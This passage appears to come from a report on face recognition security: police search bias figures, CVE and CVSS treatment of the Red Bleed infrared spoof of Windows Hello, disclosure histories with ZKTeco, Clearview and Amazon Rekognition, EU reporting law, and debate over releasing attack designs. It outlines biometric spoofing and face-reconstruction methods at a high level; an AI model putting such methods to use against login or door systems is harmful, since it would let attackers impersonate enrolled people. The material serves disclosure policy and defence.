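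The bank's published average therefore overstates how well those customers are protected. The bank's supplier may be able to reduce the difference by retraining the model, so this one best fits the label "vulnerability" of the three. The original argument works for a stranger who unlocks a phone by accident, but not for errors that an attacker can predict and select.

### The algorithm behind UK police searches

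The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured such group differences in version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Police use this software for retrospective searches, which compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database.

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a set of about 180,000 pictures, mostly custody photographs, balanced by sex and across three broad ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were enrolled and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the searches for enrolled people. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not enrolled returned at least one false match. Its last row gives the share of enrolled people the software found.

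| Group searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Enrolled people found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

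At 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable, because the 0.1% for white women has a standard error of 0.1% and may come from a single false match. The difference between white people and the other two groups is much more certain (*p* < 0.001). The evidence for an overall difference between women and men is weaker (*p* = 0.025). The laboratory made six such comparisons without correcting for their number, and a common strict correction would require *p* to be below about 0.008.

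A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but produced a different inequality, because the software then found 97.9% of enrolled Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people.

The police have not disclosed their threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate of over 99% for enrolled people "at the operational setting". If that figure comes from the same test, the setting was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The real database is more than 100 times the size of the test database, so the same threshold would produce more false matches. The ratios between groups could be larger or smaller, because the real database probably has a different balance of groups.

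The Home Office commissioned the testing in winter 2023. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, says instead that the change was both announced and reversed in November 2024.

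The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. One cannot tell how much the change harmed investigations without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said the next day in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

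A security specialist would ask who could exploit the errors. A suspect gains little when a search of his picture returns strangers, since the software usually ranks the right person first if he is enrolled. The errors would matter more to an attacker if the same software guarded a login. A specialist would also notice that police were using a version from 2020 when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But the police chose the threshold setting themselves, and a documented choice by an authorised user would not normally receive a CVE number.

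Under the fairness reading, a weakness can count as a vulnerability even without an attacker, because a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. The people at risk are those in the database, and most false matches come from the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory estimated who would appear first in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. In the arrest figures it used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests in the six groups but 9% of these false matches, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches. The laboratory also notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

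Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. The Home Office replies that trained staff review every match and look for other evidence before acting. Inspectors found that investigators did not always do this, and that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

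The fairness reading fits this case better because the harm does not depend on anyone exploiting the software. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the case as an incident, citing The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). Calling a case an incident does not oblige anyone to publish it, and the police results stayed out of public view for more than a year. By contrast, whoever assigns a CVE number must make sure the flaw becomes public or withdraw the number.

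### A weakness common to all learned models

CVE lists flaws in particular products. Even if attackers can compute adversarial images for almost any neural network, that alone does not justify a CVE entry for every face recognition product. Types of weakness belong in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The relevant entry, MITRE's *CWE-1039*, describes an automated recognition product that does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered or constructed to make it recognise the wrong thing.

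A general susceptibility is a weakness. It becomes a vulnerability when someone can use it to defeat a particular product's protection. The rules for CVE numbers do not let an organisation refuse to assign one just because the product uses machine learning. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number, while separately written products should each have their own. Assigning a number to every neural network would be of little use to administrators, because they could do nothing about most of them.

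CWE-1039 is a broad class with no more specific types beneath it, and MITRE asks people to review each case carefully before using it. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in another vulnerability database, lists only six vulnerabilities, perhaps because suppliers rarely treat adversarial errors as vulnerabilities or because they file them under other types.

One of the six is CVE-2025-26644, the entry for Red Bleed. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) credits the three researchers who built the infrared display. The class fits only loosely. Its name refers to "adversarial input perturbations", which suggests small computed changes, whereas Red Bleed mostly replayed ordinary recordings of the victim. MITRE's description is broader and can include a replay, since the attacker constructs the input. An administrator who read only the name might still look for the wrong defence.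 Adversarial training, one of the remedies MITRE lists, would not necessarily enable a detector to recognise an infrared screen.

### What a score of 5.1 measures

Microsoft gave CVE-2025-26644 a severity score of 5.1 out of 10, or "medium", under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer chooses a category for each of several questions, and each category has a fixed number. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

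Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI* = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.44

*C*, *I* and *A* are the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft rated the harm to integrity as high (0.56) and the other two as none. *AV* is the attacker's route, here local access, and *AC* is the complexity of the attack, here high. *PR* and *UI* are the existing privileges and the help from the user that the attacker needs, here none of either. The total is 5.03, which rounds up to 5.1.

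Several of these choices are debatable. Someone who logs in as the owner can usually read her files, so the harm to confidentiality could be rated high, which would raise the score to 6.7. The attacker also has to be at the computer, so access could be rated "physical" instead of "local", which would lower the original score to 4.2. These differences come from how the scorer describes the attack, not from new evidence about how well it works.

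The score does not take the success rate into account, so it would be the same if the video had worked in 100 of the 1,320 attempts. It also leaves out the cost of the display, the number of computers with the default setting and any differences between groups of users. The Face ID flaw of 2021 scored higher, at 6.8, with no published success rate.

Microsoft also published a temporal score of 4.5, which reflects that a fix exists and that the exploit code's maturity is "unproven". In CVSS, "unproven" can mean that no exploit code is available, so the rating does not contradict the researchers' results. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" on its own scale and considered exploitation "less likely". An organisation deciding how urgently to install the fix would do better to consider the experiment as well as the score, and who can get near its computers.

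### Attacks that need administrator rights

ERNW's template-planting attack on Windows Hello for Business requires administrator rights, but it gives the attacker a colleague's access to the company network. The CVE rules list increased access for an attacker as an example of a security impact, so there is a good case for counting the underlying weakness as a vulnerability.

Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* calls the flaw a vulnerability and describes Enhanced Sign-in Security as Microsoft's fix. The article recommends switching to a PIN on computers that cannot run Enhanced Sign-in Security. For the owners of those computers, the flaw is in practice a design limit, even if it is formally called a vulnerability.

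Microsoft treats at least some Windows Hello flaws that require such rights as vulnerabilities. On 14 April 2026 it published CVE-2026-27906 with a fix. The official description, reproduced in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-27906* (2026), says only that improper input validation lets an authorised attacker bypass a security feature locally. It does not mention face templates or ERNW, so there is no basis for treating the two flaws as the same.

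The entry has a score of 4.4 and lists the privileges required as high. If no privileges were required and everything else stayed the same, the score would be 6.2. The need for high privileges therefore lowered the score, but Microsoft still numbered and fixed the flaw.

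## How a finding is reported

Microsoft fixed the infrared flaws in Windows Hello after outside researchers reported them. Most such reports follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. This gives users a chance to install the fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The practice developed for software, where a finder can often prove that a flaw exists with a short program that works every time. A finding about face recognition may depend on an experiment with volunteers, and the finder may not know who made the model.

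### The steps of coordinated disclosure

ISO/IEC 29147 describes the process, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the supplier's internal work on the flaw. A typical case has eight steps:

1. The finder works out who can change the faulty part, which may not be the company whose name is on the product. Many suppliers publish a security address, sometimes in a standard file on their website called security.txt.
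2. The finder sends a private report, preferably encrypted, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack. The supplier acknowledges it and gives it a case number.
3. The supplier's engineers try to reproduce the attack and ask the finder about anything that doesn't work.
4. The supplier rates the severity, which affects how soon it starts on a fix.
5. The supplier develops and tests the fix.
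6. The two sides agree on a publication date.
7. The supplier publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the remedy, usually with a CVE number.
8. The advisory credits the finder by name, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous. Credit is often the only reward.

In practice, the finder and the supplier discuss the publication date early, because a supplier with no deadline may never finish a fix. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the supplier. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, allows 120. These periods suit software patches, but a face recognition supplier may have to collect new images and retrain a model, which can take longer.

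A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help when a supplier does not answer or when several suppliers share a flaw. In the European Union, the NIS2 directive requires each member state to appoint a national incident response team as coordinator and to let finders report anonymously.

### What a face recognition report needs

If a door terminal sends private files to anyone who makes a certain request, a finder can report the flaw by giving the software version and the request, and the supplier's engineers can reproduce it. A report of an attack on face recognition needs more detail because the result varies with the people, the camera and the settings. The table shows the main details for Red Bleed, the infrared video attack on Windows Hello, and for the reconstruction of faces from Amazon Rekognition's scores.

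| Detail | Red Bleed | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Windows Hello, with camera modules from HP, Dell and Lenovo | Amazon's face comparison service, model version 7, used in March 2026 |
| Threshold | Windows Hello's own setting | Confidence scores of 80, 90 and 99 |
| People | 22 volunteers | 3,000 enrolled photographs from LFW, a public research collection |
| Attempts | 20 per person on each module, 1,320 in all | One rebuilt face per photograph, after 100 score queries |
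| Success | 100% | 92.8% at a threshold of 99 |
| Live-face check | Default setting; the attack failed with enhanced anti-spoofing on | None; the researchers submitted image files |

The number of people matters as much as the number of attempts. All 1,320 Red Bleed attempts succeeded, 60 for each of 22 volunteers. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a true success rate below about 99.77% with 95% confidence. But a recording that works once will probably work again. If each volunteer is counted only once, 22 successes out of 22 rule out only a rate below about 87% with the same confidence (0.87²² ≈ 0.05), and even this assumes that the volunteers resemble other users.

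Finders should also record the order of the attempts, because a system may react to failures. Hu and colleagues mention that Windows Hello, with enhanced anti-spoofing on, raises its detection threshold each time a genuine user fails. The supplier also needs to know how often genuine users pass under the same conditions, because raising the threshold to stop an attack is a workable fix only if those users still get in.

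The supplier can judge severity partly from the attacker's costs, such as the price of the Red Bleed display. Kim and colleagues put Amazon's query fees at about $0.20 for the first target and $0.10 for each additional target, so these fees would not deter an attacker.

A demonstration video is often the quickest way to prove an attack, but for face recognition it contains someone's face. Before Microsoft's fix, a near-infrared recording of a volunteer could unlock that person's computer. Hu and colleagues obtained written consent for academic use of the volunteers' data and deleted each person's enrolment right after the test, with that person present. Only one volunteer agreed to appear in public material. A finder who plans to send recordings to a supplier also needs consent for that and a secure way to send them.

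### Red Bleed from report to publication

Hu and colleagues found the flaw by accident while studying polarised light as a way to detect three-dimensional fakes. They reported it as soon as they confirmed that the attack worked.

| Date | Event | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | The team reports the attack to Microsoft, HP, Dell and Lenovo | 0 |
| 18 January 2025 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour | 115 |
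| 20 January 2025 | Microsoft plans a full fix for June | 117 |
| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft releases the fix and the CVE entry | 195 |
| 13 August 2025 | The conference that published the paper opens | 322 |

All four companies replied promptly with case numbers, and the team sent each a full technical report. HP, Dell and Lenovo verified the findings and left the fix to Microsoft. This was sensible because the attack worked on all three companies' cameras and Microsoft could change the login software for all of them at once. It also meant their customers depended on Microsoft's schedule.

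The team worked with Microsoft to examine enhanced anti-spoofing and told the other companies that it stopped the attack. Users who knew this could have protected themselves before the fix existed by switching the setting on. Hu and colleagues mention no public advice to do so. Such advice might have led attackers to the flaw, but without it everyone on the default setting remained exposed.

A strict 90-day deadline would have expired on 24 December 2024, more than three weeks before Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. The researchers instead planned to submit a paper to a leading security conference in January. They told the companies this when asked, and none objected. Microsoft asked to see the submission, and the researchers then agreed to publish nothing until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. Microsoft completed the fix about two months earlier than planned.

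The public entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644*, contains much less than the private report. Its description does not mention infrared, a display or the setting that stops the attack, so it would be little help to the owner of a computer that cannot be updated quickly. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about computers kept off the internet, because they often get updates late and the attack doesn't need a network connection.

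Administrators who can update also need the right version number. Hu and colleagues name a single update, KB5055523, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-26644* (2025) lists different corrected builds for different versions of Windows 10. CIRCL's *MSRC_CVE-2025-26644* (2025), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces Microsoft's advisory in a standard machine-readable format, so an organisation can automatically check its computers against lists of corrected builds.

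### The Rekognition paper and Amazon

Kim and colleagues do not mention a report to Amazon in their paper or its supplement. They write in their ethical statement that they worked in a controlled setting and did not attack any real-world deployment. This addresses whether the experiment harmed anyone, but not whether Amazon had a chance to respond before publication. The researchers may have told Amazon without writing about it.

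The researchers had reason to notify Amazon, even though the attack uses scores that Amazon returns on purpose and an earlier paper had published the basic method in 2024. The new attack succeeded at the strict threshold where the old one had almost always failed. Only Amazon can change the model or the detail of the scores, and it could also have warned customers who pass scores on to their own users. Notifying Amazon would have taken little effort, and readers would have learned from its answer whether it regarded the result as a flaw.

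### ZKTeco's unanswered emails

The security company Kaspersky found 24 flaws in a ZKTeco door terminal that recognises faces and also accepts passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. According to *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, many of the flaws came from one error in a database library, so Kaspersky grouped all 24 under six CVE numbers.

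These were ordinary software errors, so Kaspersky did not need volunteers or success rates to prove them. They still undermined face recognition. *Kaspersky Researchers Flag Numerous Security Vulnerabilities in ZKTeco Access Control Systems* (Nassar-Smith, 2024) describes one that let an attacker add his own photograph to the system and then use it to enter restricted areas.

GCVE's *CVE-2023-3940* (2024) gives the dates for a flaw that let anyone on the network read any file on the terminal. Georgy Kiguradze of Kaspersky discovered it in late April 2023. Kaspersky first wrote to ZKTeco's security address almost five months later, on 19 September, and again on 3 October. On 20 December it sent the details unencrypted. It published the entry 153 days later, on 21 May 2024, with the note "No response from vendor". GCVE's *CVE-2023-3943* (2024) records the same contact dates for another of the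 flaws.

Kaspersky (2024) stated in a June press release that it had shared all its findings with the manufacturer, ZKTeco, before publication. The dates support this, but the statement could suggest that ZKTeco had taken part. Two days later, Nassar-Smith reported that ZKTeco had not released any patches, so owners of the terminals had learned of the flaws without getting a fix.

The flaws entered the catalogue even though ZKTeco did not respond, because Kaspersky is one of the organisations that can assign CVE numbers. A finder without that authority would have had to ask another organisation to assign them.

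Other researchers had similar trouble with ZKTeco. In June 2023 the security company Synacktiv wrote to ZKTeco's service address to ask for an encryption key so it could report a flaw in a different device. ZKTeco asked for more details the same day, then stopped answering.

In an earlier case, described in a Trend Micro advisory, researchers reported a flaw in the FaceDepot 7B, a ZKTeco face recognition tablet, through the Zero Day Initiative in December 2019. The flaw let an attacker create users, make them administrators and download enrolled faces. ZKTeco replied once, acknowledging the report without confirming the flaw, and the disclosure period ran out on 30 April 2020. According to Trend Micro, the company eventually released an update for a related flaw in the same product. A supplier that does not answer may therefore still be working on a fix without the finder knowing.

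### Clearview AI and the declined bounty

Clearview AI sells police a face search service built on photographs from the web. In April 2020, Mossab Hussein of the Dubai security company SpiderSilk was in dispute with Clearview over a misconfigured server he had found. The server required a password but let anyone register as a new user. According to ID Tech's *Clearview AI Source Code Cloud Repository Left Exposed Following Security Flaw*, the server contained Clearview's source code and the keys to its cloud storage. That storage held about 70,000 videos filmed at face height in the lobby of a New York apartment building.

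Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, said the flaw had exposed no personally identifiable information or biometric identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with the videos, since a resident's face can identify her even if nobody has computed a template from it. He also said the building's management had permitted the filming, but the residents may not have agreed to it.

Ton-That accused SpiderSilk of extortion. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* reports that emails between the companies did not confirm this. Hussein said he had refused a reward from Clearview because accepting it would have prevented him from making the flaw public. If so, Clearview offered money for silence without Hussein demanding it. But both articles rely on TechCrunch's reporting, so they do not corroborate each other.

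Clearview ran a bug bounty programme, which pays finders for reports, through HackerOne. Ton-That stressed that SpiderSilk had not been part of it. Such programmes often require finders to keep a flaw confidential until the company agrees to publication, and a finder who wants to publish may have to give up the payment. An accusation of extortion is harder to sustain if the finder states in the first message that the report does not depend on a reward.

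Ton-That said Clearview had responded to the report by changing the exposed keys and auditing the server to confirm that nobody else had got in.

### Flaws without an obvious recipient

A person who gets past a bank's face login sees only the bank's app, which doesn't show where the recognition model came from. The model may come from a specialist supplier that also sells it to other banks, in which case only the supplier knows who its customers are. It may also be a free public download, and then nobody has a complete list of its users. The finder can tell the bank about the flaw, but the model's other users may never hear of it.

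Hardware can raise the same problem. ZKTeco's terminals are also sold under other names, and GCVE lists two models from the brand Smartec as affected, "and possibly others". Owners whose brand is not on the list cannot tell from it whether their terminals are safe. Hu and colleagues warn that Red Bleed may also affect iris and palmprint readers that use near-infrared light, and they urge affected suppliers to publish advisories. They could not write to every maker of such readers, so the published paper may have been the first warning some makers received.

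Cloud services make it hard to reproduce a result. When Kim's team repeated the 2024 attack on Rekognition, it succeeded in 21.1% of cases at a threshold of 80, compared with 27.0% in the original paper. The difference was larger on AgeDB at a threshold of 90, where success fell from 17.7% to 6.6%. The team suspects that the earlier researchers used version 6 of Amazon's model, but could only infer this from publication dates, and an outsider cannot install an old version of a cloud model to check. If a supplier changes its model without publishing a version number, a finder also cannot tell whether an attack stopped working because of a fix or an unrelated update.

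A service's terms may forbid reverse engineering, automated queries or attempts to bypass its security. A researcher who breaks them risks losing her account or facing a lawsuit, even if she enrolls only her own face. Suppliers have legitimate reasons for these terms, since a criminal preparing an attack sends the same queries as a researcher. But the terms are more likely to discourage the researcher, because she intends to publish under her own name.

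Researchers have no suitable contact for some findings. If a researcher discovers that a police search returns more false matches for Black women, the supplier's security team may reply that no attacker is involved and close the case. The supplier may refer her to the police, who chose the match threshold, and the police may refer her back to the supplier. She could submit the case to the AI Incident Database, but neither the supplier nor the police would have to respond.

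### Flaw reports and legal protection for researchers

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) address several of these problems for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. They propose standard flaw reports, with rules of conduct for researchers, so that companies can reproduce and sort reports more easily. They also want companies to accept reports of a broad range of flaws, not only security bugs, and to offer researchers a legal safe harbour. Finally, they propose a shared system for passing a report to everyone the flaw may affect, because the same flaw often occurs in several companies' products.

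The proposals would need some changes for face recognition. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to reproduce a flaw by typing in the same text, although the answers may vary. Reproducing Red Bleed required a special display and recordings of enrolled people, so a standard form would need fields for the threshold, the people tested and the live-face check. Shared distribution applies more directly, since adversarial images also transfer between recognition models and products may share a model.

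In a safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow its rules. Such a promise would have been most useful in the Clearview case if it had covered anyone acting in good faith, including people outside the bounty programme. The promise does not bind prosecutors, other companies or the people whose faces a researcher uses. For example, a European researcher who computes templates of strangers' faces still has to comply with data-protection law.

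Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers. It also covers only work on security flaws, so a study of unequal error rates across demographic groups may not qualify.

### What the law requires

The finders in these cases chose to report. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require suppliers and operators to report some events.

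| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | Manufacturer, to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available |
| CRA | Manufacturer, to the same bodies | Severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month later |
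| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data, to the data-protection authority | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR | The same organisation, to the people affected | Breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |

The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products sold earlier. The duty to report a flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. An experiment with consenting volunteers does not meet that condition, so a finding like Red Bleed would not have to be reported under this rule. On the public evidence, the ZKTeco flaw that exposed the terminal's files would not have to be reported either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation of the flaw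 on the day Kaspersky published it.

Most of the CRA's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact address for reports, and they will have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay. A company that ignored emails like Kaspersky's would probably be in breach. The law also classes biometric readers as "important" products. Manufacturers of these readers can assess their own compliance if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes; otherwise they need an outside assessor. The CRA generally does not cover cloud services sold on their own, such as Rekognition, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work.

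The GDPR's notification duties depend on what happened to the data, whatever the cause. A flaw that nobody has used to reach personal data does not require a breach notice, but an open database may require one even if a researcher is the only person known to have accessed it. The organisation need not tell the people affected if encryption made the data unintelligible to whoever obtained it, which gives operators another reason to protect stored templates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and requiring that notice only when the risk is high.

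A private report can therefore start a legal deadline. Once a researcher shows an operator convincing evidence that outsiders have accessed its enrolled faces, the operator is aware of a breach and the 72 hours begin. The operator must notify the authority within that time, even if the two sides agree to tell the public later.

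## How much of a finding to publish

A finder who has reported a flaw privately still has to decide how much to tell everyone else. This involves four separate decisions:

- whether to announce that a product has a flaw
- whether to explain the cause, for example that a login accepts any moving infrared picture
- whether to give results, such as how many attempts succeeded and on whom
- whether to release the means of attack, such as working code or hardware designs

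A computer's owner only needs to know that a flaw exists to switch to a PIN. Other manufacturers need the cause to check their own products, and anyone deciding how urgently to act needs the results. Working code saves both researchers and attackers the effort of rebuilding the attack. When CERT/CC, the coordination centre, announced its 45-day rule in October 2000, it continued to withhold programs that exploit the flaws it published, according to Government Technology.

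### Three positions

Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, describe full disclosure as making all the details public immediately. Its supporters can argue:

1. Attackers will find the flaw whether or not the researcher publishes it.
2. Suppliers fix flaws only under public pressure.
3. Users can protect themselves once they know the details.
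4. Therefore the researcher should publish everything at once.

Most security researchers wait for a fix or a deadline, for these reasons:

1. Before a fix exists, the details help attackers more than users.
2. Most suppliers will fix a flaw if they receive a private report and a deadline.
3. The fix then reaches most devices.
4. After that, the details help people who build defences more than they help attackers.
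5. Therefore the researcher should publish everything, but only after the fix or the deadline.

The best case for withholding is about code and designs, not the news that a flaw exists:

1. Many devices will never receive a fix.
2. Working code and designs allow people to attack who could not have developed the method themselves.
3. Suppliers and trusted researchers can test their defences with a private copy.
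4. Therefore the researcher should keep code and designs private, even after a fix.

### How soon attackers would find the flaw

USENIX, the association that runs the conference where the Red Bleed paper appeared, warns researchers that attackers may discover a flaw independently. *Wallbleed* describes a flaw in the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, that leaked fragments of other people's traffic. The team had been collecting measurements since October 2021 when two other researchers independently found the same flaw in 2023.

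However, the argument for full publication also depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw on their own. Suppose 100,000 computers never receive a fix, and their owners replace them at a steady rate over five years. If attackers have the designs from the first day, the total exposure is 250,000 computer-years. Releasing the designs accounts for 160,000 of these, or 64%, if attackers would otherwise have needed two years to develop the attack, but only about 10% if they would have needed three months.

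Someone else may find the same vulnerability independently, which is a good reason to tell the supplier immediately, as USENIX expects. But that risk doesn't justify publishing attack designs unless attackers are already close to having their own.

### Pressure on suppliers

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives some support to the claim that suppliers need pressure. In CERT/CC's experience, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force a supplier to act if they have no responsible way to publish. But CERT/CC also considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

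Microsoft fixed the Red Bleed flaw early. It had no fixed deadline, but it knew that a paper was coming. ZKTeco, however, had released no patches the month after Kaspersky published its findings. Full publication is therefore not always needed to make a supplier act, nor always enough. Researchers can probably apply most of the available pressure with a firm date and a credible announcement, neither of which requires working code.

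### People who did not choose the system

Someone who uses face login on her own computer can turn it off when she hears about a flaw. An employee whose office door has a face recognition terminal usually can't, and neither can a person whose custody photograph is in a police database. Their employer or the police chose the system, so telling these people about a flaw does not enable them to fix it.

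This weakens the claim that users can protect themselves, but it is also another reason to publish. People who had no say in the system may have no other way to learn that it puts them at risk. An announcement without the code is enough for them to complain or ask for another way to enter the building.

Attack methods against face recognition also stay useful for a long time. People can't change their faces, so an infrared recording of someone's face may still work in five years on a camera that nobody has updated. Cameras in doors and gates often stay in service at least that long.

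### The Red Bleed release

Hu and colleagues knew that offline computers would get the patch late and that iris and palmprint readers might share the weakness. They acknowledge that those readers may be hard to fix and that publication could expose them to attack. They ask suppliers to retire vulnerable devices sooner.

They nevertheless released the code and hardware designs after Microsoft's update. *USENIX Security '25 Artifact Appendix* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) describes a package that also includes assembly instructions, trained models and an online demonstration. They published all this to let others reproduce the work, to encourage better defences and to warn people before criminals discovered the method.

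There are strong reasons to publish the cause and the results. Makers of iris readers, for example, needed to know that someone had built an infrared display. The case for releasing the designs is weaker. Microsoft reproduced the attack from documents and videos the team sent it, so a supplier with good engineers does not need a public release. The paper's appendix lists the test subject's consent as the only ethical consideration, although the main text discusses the danger to unpatched devices.

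There are practical objections to withholding the designs. A small maker of palmprint readers might need the display to test its products, and someone would have to check that each person who asked for the designs was genuine. A skilled attacker could probably rebuild the display from the paper's explanation, but less skilled attackers would have found it harder. The team could have given the designs to manufacturers on request for a year or two before releasing them to everyone. That would probably have kept most of the benefit of publishing them and given owners time to replace some of the older devices.

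In its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), USENIX introduced a policy for the 2025 conference that required researchers to make their results public or explain why they could not. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX may reject a paper, even after accepting it, if its authors do not share their code and data.

The rules allow exceptions. For 2026, USENIX let researchers withhold an attack method if others could misuse it before defences were in place. Its call for artifacts cites exploits for flaws that have no fix yet as an example of material that may raise ethical concerns. USENIX had already told researchers in its 2025 guidelines that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, refers its authors to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy.

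For its 2027 conference, USENIX asks researchers to show reviewers their code in confidence where possible, even if "adversarial risk" prevents public release. Reviewers can then check a result without the code being released to attackers, but later researchers cannot build on the code. USENIX has also made the ethics appendix optional that year, though it still strongly encourages including one.

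### A pattern that hides its wearer

Suppose a researcher discovers a face-paint pattern that hides its wearer from a city's cameras. The police use the cameras to search for missing people and to track protesters. Normally, the researcher would tell the supplier first so it could retrain its model. But the fix would also help the police identify protesters.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of face recognition to show how defences against adversarial attacks can help those in power suppress dissent. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* describes a possible arms race in which protesters switch from masks to patterned clothes and glasses, and the state responds by identifying them by their irises or the way they walk.

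*Wallbleed* describes a similar conflict over a flaw in the Great Firewall, since reporting it would help a censor. The team decided to report the flaw because it leaked data in a way that endangered ordinary users and fixing it would not make censorship more effective, but the operators fixed it first. The team would have felt no obligation to report an error that only let some traffic escape censorship. "Our allegiance is not to bug-fixing in the abstract," they write. By the same reasoning, the researcher should warn the city if a flaw exposes stored faces, but she has no duty to tell it first about a pattern that hides only people who choose to wear it.

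This reasoning assumes that the system itself does harm. Someone who believes the cameras are lawful and save lives could reasonably object that a researcher has no authority to decide otherwise. The Great Firewall study was also controversial. CyberInsider's *Wallbleed flaw in China's Great Firewall exposed private data* reports that the conference accepted the study but did not endorse its methodology, although the reported concern was about experimenting on a government system, not about when to report the flaw.

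Koch and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 security papers in their sample reported telling the responsible party about a problem, compared with 4 of the 19 privacy papers. The sample is small, and some researchers may have told the responsible party without mentioning it in the paper. Koch and colleagues argue that the difference may be reasonable because not all of the usual arguments for disclosure apply to privacy research.

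*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) recommends starting with the people whom the research could harm or benefit, which the researcher can do without settling whether the cameras are good or bad. Few missing people would be wearing the pattern, so it would do little harm to most searches. However, the search team needs to know that the cameras can miss someone, so that it doesn't treat the lack of a match as proof that the person was never there.

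Protesters need to know how often the pattern fails. Even the most effective paint in the Luxembourg experiment often failed on real faces, so a protester who relied on it could easily be identified. As with cloaked photographs, a better model could also defeat the pattern later if the police kept the video. Paint may also attract attention, and USENIX mentions the same danger for anonymity tools whose use others can detect. That matters less if the wearer wants attention. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group whose real purpose in wearing such make-up was to protest against police face recognition.

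Borsukiewicz and colleagues intended their pattern for people with a strong interest in privacy at public events, such as legal protests. They argue that misuse is not a serious concern because covering the face is simpler and hides it better. That is a good reason to expect little extra crime, but it also means the pattern gives protesters little advantage over a mask, except where masks are forbidden. The military might also use the pattern, since the paper mentions military applications and the Luxembourg Army funded the research. The team withheld its collections of altered and generated faces.

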